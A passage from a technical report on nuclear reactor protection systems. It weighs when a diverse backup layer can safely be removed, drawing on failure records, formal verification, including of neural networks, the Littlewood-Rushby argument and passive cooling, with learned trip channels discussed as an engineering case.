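| ONR's safety assessment principles | Guidance for inspectors | They cover computer-based systems but need interpretation for AI |
| Technical standards | Binding only where a law, regulation or licence adopts them | Existing nuclear standards are the starting point |
| Paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC | Neither a requirement nor guidance | It sets out shared principles |
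| Reports by Adelard | Consultants' research | They propose methods and further research |
| ONR's sandbox report | Not a formal regulatory position | It describes lessons from two groups of applications |
| The IAEA's 2025 report | Advisory | It introduces uses of AI and ways to manage them |

An owner who wanted to install a learned trip channel today would therefore have to justify it under rules meant for conventional equipment. In the United States and Britain, the easiest to justify would be an extra channel that can start a shutdown but never block one, with the existing protection system still in place.

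## When could a protective layer safely be removed?

A plant that adds a learned trip channel to its existing protection system has one more layer to buy, test and maintain, so its owner may reasonably ask whether an older layer could be removed. A layer can be removed safely if something else performs the same safety function in the same conditions and would not fail from the same cause as the layers that remain. Few digital systems have evidence that they meet these conditions, and regulators know of no method for producing it for a learned model. The evidence more often supports using a simpler backup than having no backup.

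### The case for fewer layers

The US industry's main complaint is that diverse backups discourage plants from replacing old equipment. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, a white paper for the Nuclear Energy Institute, Campbell (2022) argues that the cost of the extra equipment, engineering and maintenance delays safer technology. One utility reported that digital upgrades cut reactor trips related to feedwater controls by 95 per cent and those related to turbine controls by 83 per cent in boiling-water reactors, and cut trips related to turbine controls by 74 per cent in pressurised water reactors.

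Those figures are good evidence for digital control, which reduces the number of demands on the protection system. But the utility achieved them while the 1993 backup policy was in force, so they do not show how a digital protection system would perform without a backup.

Complexity is a better argument for removing a layer. Campbell reports that aviation experts have linked the complexity of diverse systems to errors that led to accidents. A backup can also trip the reactor when nothing is wrong. Suppose this happens once every ten years, and in one trip in a million the cooling then fails and the core is damaged. These false trips would add 10⁻⁷ per year to the frequency of core damage.

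Whether that is worth accepting depends on what the backup does. If it backs up a reactor trip that would otherwise fail 10⁻⁴ times a year, and one missed trip in ten would damage the core, it prevents about 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents a year, a hundred times more than it causes. The result is different if it backs up the digital system that starts a reserve cooling pump. In the earlier example, core-damage accidents rose by only 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year if that system always failed. If it actually fails once in 1,000 demands, even a perfect backup would prevent only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ accidents a year, while its false trips would cause 200 times as many, so removing the backup would make the plant safer.

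NEI's draft *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) adds that diverse systems divert resources from more important safety work. It points out that the average calculated frequency of core damage at US plants fell tenfold between 1992 and 2020, and attributes this to concentrating on the largest risks. Much else changed at the plants in those years, so the figure does not isolate the effect of having fewer backups.

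Campbell also writes that research on nuclear plant events found errors in system requirements to be their leading contributor, and a backup built to the same requirements would share those errors. This is a sound objection to writing the same program twice, but a weaker one to a backup that measures something else and has its own requirements. It is not a reason to remove the second layer.

EPRI's *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010) recommends defensive design as an alternative to relying on diversity alone. For example, a program can repeat the same steps in every cycle, whether the plant is in normal operation or in an accident, so that an accident does not start code that has never run before. This removes many triggers of failure. It would not have prevented the hypothetical error in which a pressure rate of 260 wrapped round to 4, because the same steps would have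 run with a larger number.

Campbell favours modern hazard analysis, in which engineers systematically search a design for unsafe actions. Researchers gave teams using this method some real designs without telling them about known defects, and the teams found the defects. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many unknown defects such a team would miss. Campbell himself calls hazard analysis and diversity complementary.

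### The backup at Hinkley Point C

ONR (2024), a review of the regulator's own influence on the design of Hinkley Point C, the British EPR under construction in Somerset, acknowledged that the hard-wired backup had required substantial design, testing and approval work, as well as more space and cooling. The developer lists 36 protection-system cabinets instead of 18, and an extra floor on two buildings, among the changes connected with the ventilation redesign. It said in January 2024 that meeting British regulations had taken 7,000 design changes, 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete.

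ONR estimates that the changes to instrumentation and ventilation added less than 2 per cent to the concrete in the main civil works. But concrete is a poor measure of cost, and ONR accepts that the design changes took more effort than EDF and AREVA had expected.

Watt-Logic, an energy consultancy's blog, calls the backup one of the most expensive changes and describes it as protection against cyber attack and rare events. But ONR says it objected to the original design because both computer platforms ran on software and the same company had originally developed them. Resistance to cyber attack became an important benefit later. ONR says that without the backup the owner would have to spend much more effort on protecting the computers, so removing a layer can create more work elsewhere.

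The developer could have argued that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but ONR says the developer never did. Bishop (2025), who has long experience of assessing control systems, writes in *Nuclear regulations in transition* that he has seen no operator make this argument. He accepts that this reluctance can lead to more complex designs. So nobody has properly tested whether a cheaper arrangement would have been good enough.

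The government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concludes that regulators often make overly conservative and costly decisions. It recommends that the government, not individual regulators, decide how much risk is tolerable. The government intends to carry out the recommendations by the end of 2027, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. A more permissive standard could remove the legal requirement for some layers, but it would not make the remaining layers more reliable.

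### What failure records can prove

EPRI studied digital failures at US plants from 1987 to 2006. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, summarises the results. EPRI identified 504 events and had enough information to evaluate 322 of them.

| Type of system | Events evaluated | Events with a defect common to redundant channels |
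| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-related | 49 | 27 |
| Not safety-related | 273 | 77 |

None of the 49 safety-related events was an actual common-cause failure of a whole system. EPRI found one potential failure of that kind linked to software, in which a self-test could have blocked emergency injection signals. EPRI's description matches the load sequencers at Turkey Point.

Industry can fairly cite this record as evidence that such failures are rare. But more than half of the safety-related events involved a defect shared by several channels, so the channels were often not independent. If those 27 defects were a random sample, the testing formula would put the proportion of shared defects that disable a whole system at no more than about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They were not a random sample, because EPRI could count only defects that somebody had noticed and reported.

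The record also doesn't include how often the systems had to act, which is the most important number for estimating reliability. If they had met 500 real demands without a failure, the formula would support a pfd of about 0.006, but that figure would apply only to the common disturbances that make up most of such a record.

Newer data have the same gap. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, found 43 digital events among 1,580 reports that US plants sent to the NRC from 2016 to 2023. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips, about 5.6 per cent of the total. Liu and colleagues also examined 636 events in an industry database and found no recorded cause for 88 per cent of the hardware-related events and 61 per cent of the software-related events. They concluded that the data cannot yet support routine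 reliability estimates, partly because the databases do not consistently record demands or operating hours.

The largest operating record without a common-cause failure comes from other industries. Gibson (2022), in *Risk Informed Design*, reports that certified industrial controllers had run for more than 2 billion combined hours without such a failure in their platform software, the operating software that every user shares. This is strong evidence about the platform, but it does not cover the program that each plant writes to run on it, where a wrong trip limit would be. Combined hours also do not show how long each controller ran. If 100,000 controllers supplied them, each ran for little more than two years on average, and a fault triggered by a date in the third year could still stop them all.

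The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to let owners use their best estimate of the probability of a digital common-cause failure. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff declined because there was too little experience, the same reason Dorman had given. However, reviewers may accept a pessimistic probability below 1 if it is justified. EPRI, the industry's own research institute, has also written that there is no generally accepted method for determining digital failure probabilities.

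### What a mathematical proof covers

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical specification and prove that a program meets it for every permitted input, however rare. Operating records cannot provide this evidence. A small program can check each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust its author.

The main obstacle to formal verification of software has been labour. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. To keep the work manageable, engineers may prove only one property, such as that a program cannot crash with a memory error. They may also prove it only for programs that do one thing at a time and for inputs up to a set size.

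Those limits would matter less in a reactor than in most software, because a trip program can run as a single loop that reads a fixed number of sensors. The greater limitation is that the property only rules out memory errors, so the program can still compare the pressure with the wrong threshold.

Engineers would want to prove that a trip program signals a trip whenever the pressure falls faster than the limit. Attempting this proof would have exposed the wrapped number, because the program fails to signal a trip at a rate of 260. At Turkey Point, engineers could have tried to prove that a genuine signal starts the equipment at every step of the self-test. The proof would have failed for five of the sixteen steps.

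**A proof cannot correct a specification that is wrong or incomplete.** Suppose the specification requires less emergency cooling when the water level in the pressuriser is high. A program proven to follow it would repeat the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island. If the specification doesn't say what should happen when a sensor sticks, the proof doesn't cover that case either. If requirements errors are the leading problem, as Campbell reports, proofs do not solve it.

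A proof about software also does nothing to prevent worn breakers, failed power supplies or wrongly calibrated sensors. Suppose a shared software defect makes four channels fail together once in 10,000 demands, and other shared causes do so 5 times in 100,000. Proving the software free of defects would lower the total probability of failure per demand from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, a threefold improvement. An independent backup that fails once in 1,000 demands would lower the original total a thousandfold.

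#### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also prove some properties of a trained network. A common method calculates the range of values that each part of the network could produce and carries the ranges forward to the output. Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1:

output = max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*)

Each term can be anything from 0 to 1, so the quick method gives an upper bound of 2 for the output. But the two terms can never both be positive, so the output never exceeds 1. Proving this requires treating *x* above *y* and *y* above *x* as separate cases. In a larger network, every unit that can switch on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce as many as 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, though good tools avoid checking most of them.

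Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified networks with 300 such units for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that within set ranges of distance and speed, many of the networks would never indicate that the way was clear when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead. Newer tools can handle larger networks.

A protection model is harder to verify. Engineers could prove that a small error in a pressure reading never cancels a trip, but to prove that the model trips the reactor for every dangerous pipe break, they would need a formula that separates dangerous readings from harmless ones. If they had a complete formula, they could build a conventional trip from it and would not need the model. Proofs are therefore more useful for setting limits on a learned model than for showing that it can replace a protective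 layer.

### A channel that may contain no faults

Littlewood and Rushby's argument, which the case for a second layer introduced briefly, gives simple equipment a special value. Channel A is complex and probably contains faults, but tests support a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no design faults at all, and assessors put the chance that it contains any at 10⁻². The calculation has three steps:

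1. If B has no faults, it never fails, so the pair can fail only if B has a fault.
2. If B does have a fault, assume the worst, that B fails whenever A does. The pair then fails as often as A, on 10⁻⁴ of demands.
3. The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶.

Nobody has to show that the two channels find different demands difficult, which the experiments on diverse software found so hard to establish.

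The result depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can bring the plant to a safe state alone.
- A's figure comes from demands like those the plant will actually meet.
- The 10⁻² covers mistakes in B's specification. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, defines perfection by the critical claims in the safety case for this reason, since software can be correct by its own specification and still fail.
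- Analysts treat hardware failures separately, because a design without faults can still have a relay that sticks.
- The assessors' doubts about A and B are unrelated.

The last assumption is the hardest to justify. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that the simple product does not remove this kind of dependence. For example, an assessor who learned that the plant's hazard analysis was poor would lose confidence in both channels. Littlewood and Rushby showed that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can calculate a cautious limit from only three numbers: the figures for A and B, and the chance that both channels are worthless. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the limit rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, almost all of it due to this third number.

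A 10⁻² probability that a system contains a fault is also hard to support. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* considers using the record of similar earlier products as evidence. An assessor who began with no opinion would need to see 98 fault-free products in a row before putting the chance of a fault in the next one as low as 1 per cent. A proof, exhaustive testing and a very short design could all strengthen the case.

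A learned model could serve as channel A, which requires only a measured failure rate. It cannot serve as channel B, which must be free of faults, because it has no complete specification to be checked against and its behaviour depends on too many parameters for anyone to argue that it never gives a wrong answer.

For now the model doesn't qualify even as channel A, because nobody can support a pfd for it. If assessors assume that it always fails, they can claim a pfd no better than 10⁻² for the pair, which is the chance that B has a fault. Tests of B might justify a better figure, but the model would contribute nothing to it. If researchers learn to measure a model's reliability, an owner could use one in place of a conventional computer system and keep the simple channel. The argument doesn't support removing the simple channel and keeping the model.

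### Reactors that cool themselves

In some reactors, natural physical processes can perform the function of an engineered layer. In April 1986, engineers at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho blocked its automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped from it, and the chain reaction died down without the control rods and without damage to the reactor. In 2023, operators of the HTR-PM plant in China showed in tests that both of its gas-cooled reactors could lose their decay heat naturally, with no powered cooling.

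A small enough reactor can lose its decay heat through the vessel walls, because the heat it produces depends on the volume of its core, while the heat it can lose depends on the area of its walls. Suppose a vessel can lose 1.5 megawatts this way. A reactor with 100 megawatts of heat output produces that much decay heat an hour after shutdown and less after that, so the materials around the core only have to absorb the excess heat from the first hour. A reactor that supplies 900 megawatts of electricity still produces about 40 megawatts of decay heat an hour after shutdown, and the same vessel would overheat.

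Larger reactors can use water that flows by gravity. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool the core for 72 hours without operators or mains power. But valves have to open first, and some of them need a signal from the I&C system. The plant therefore has a diverse actuation system in case the main digital system does not send it. A false signal can also do harm, because some of these valves are designed to release coolant when they open.

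Natural flow is also weak. If hot and cold water differ in density by 50 kilograms per cubic metre over a height of 10 metres, the pressure driving the flow is about 5 kilopascals, less than a hundredth of what a main coolant pump provides. Trapped gas or a partly blocked pipe could slow or stop it.

Tests of physical cooling prove more than tests of software because heat flow usually changes smoothly with temperature. Engineers can therefore predict what happens between two tested conditions, which they cannot do for software. They still have to look for sudden changes, such as boiling or an earthquake blocking an air duct.

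If cooling needs no signal, power or moving part, an owner has a good case for leaving out the automatic system that would start emergency pumps. An AI component could defeat such cooling only if it controlled something that could shut it off, such as a damper in the air duct. The owner would still have to show separately that the chain reaction stops and that the radioactive material stays confined. A power surge could damage some very small reactors more than a loss of cooling would, so passive cooling would not justify removing their second means of shutdown.

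### Removing a layer or simplifying it

| Reason for removing a layer | Evidence that would justify it | What should stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The layer hardly affects risk | Risk stays low even if the main system always fails, including the effect on displays and crew | Layers for the functions that do matter |
| The main system has a good record | Enough counted demands on the same version, including rare kinds | A backup for any kind of demand missing from the record |
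| Engineers have proved the software correct | A proof of the whole safety function, and a separate check of the specification against the plant | Protection against failures of sensors, power and hardware |
| A simple channel may be free of faults | Support for both channels' figures and for the chance of a shared mistake | The simple channel |
| The reactor cools itself | Full-scale tests, and analysis of the worst starting conditions, weather and blockages | Means of shutdown and confinement |

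The 2023 change in US policy already allows the argument in the first row. NRC staff expect more justification when an owner reduces diversity by arguing that the design is good enough, including reasons to be confident that the design is complete and correct. In its 2022 letter *SECY-22-0076, “Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures”*, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted the use of risk information but still listed a manual, software-independent way to start critical safety actions among the important design principles.

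Many of the industry's complaints are about the size and complexity of backups, and an owner can often address those without removing a layer. Suppose the main protection system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴. A full backup that detects every kind of demand and has an independent pfd of 10⁻³ brings the combined pfd to 10⁻⁷, but it may need its own cabinets, cooling and floor space. A few hard-wired trips with the same pfd as the full backup might detect only 95 per cent of demands. The combined pfd is then about 5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from demands the trips cannot detect.

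That is 50 times worse than with the full backup, but 20 times better than with none. The designers can also choose which demands the backup leaves out. If the missing 5 per cent develop slowly enough for operators to act, using separate gauges and controls, and the operators fail one time in ten, the combined figure improves to about 6 × 10⁻⁷.
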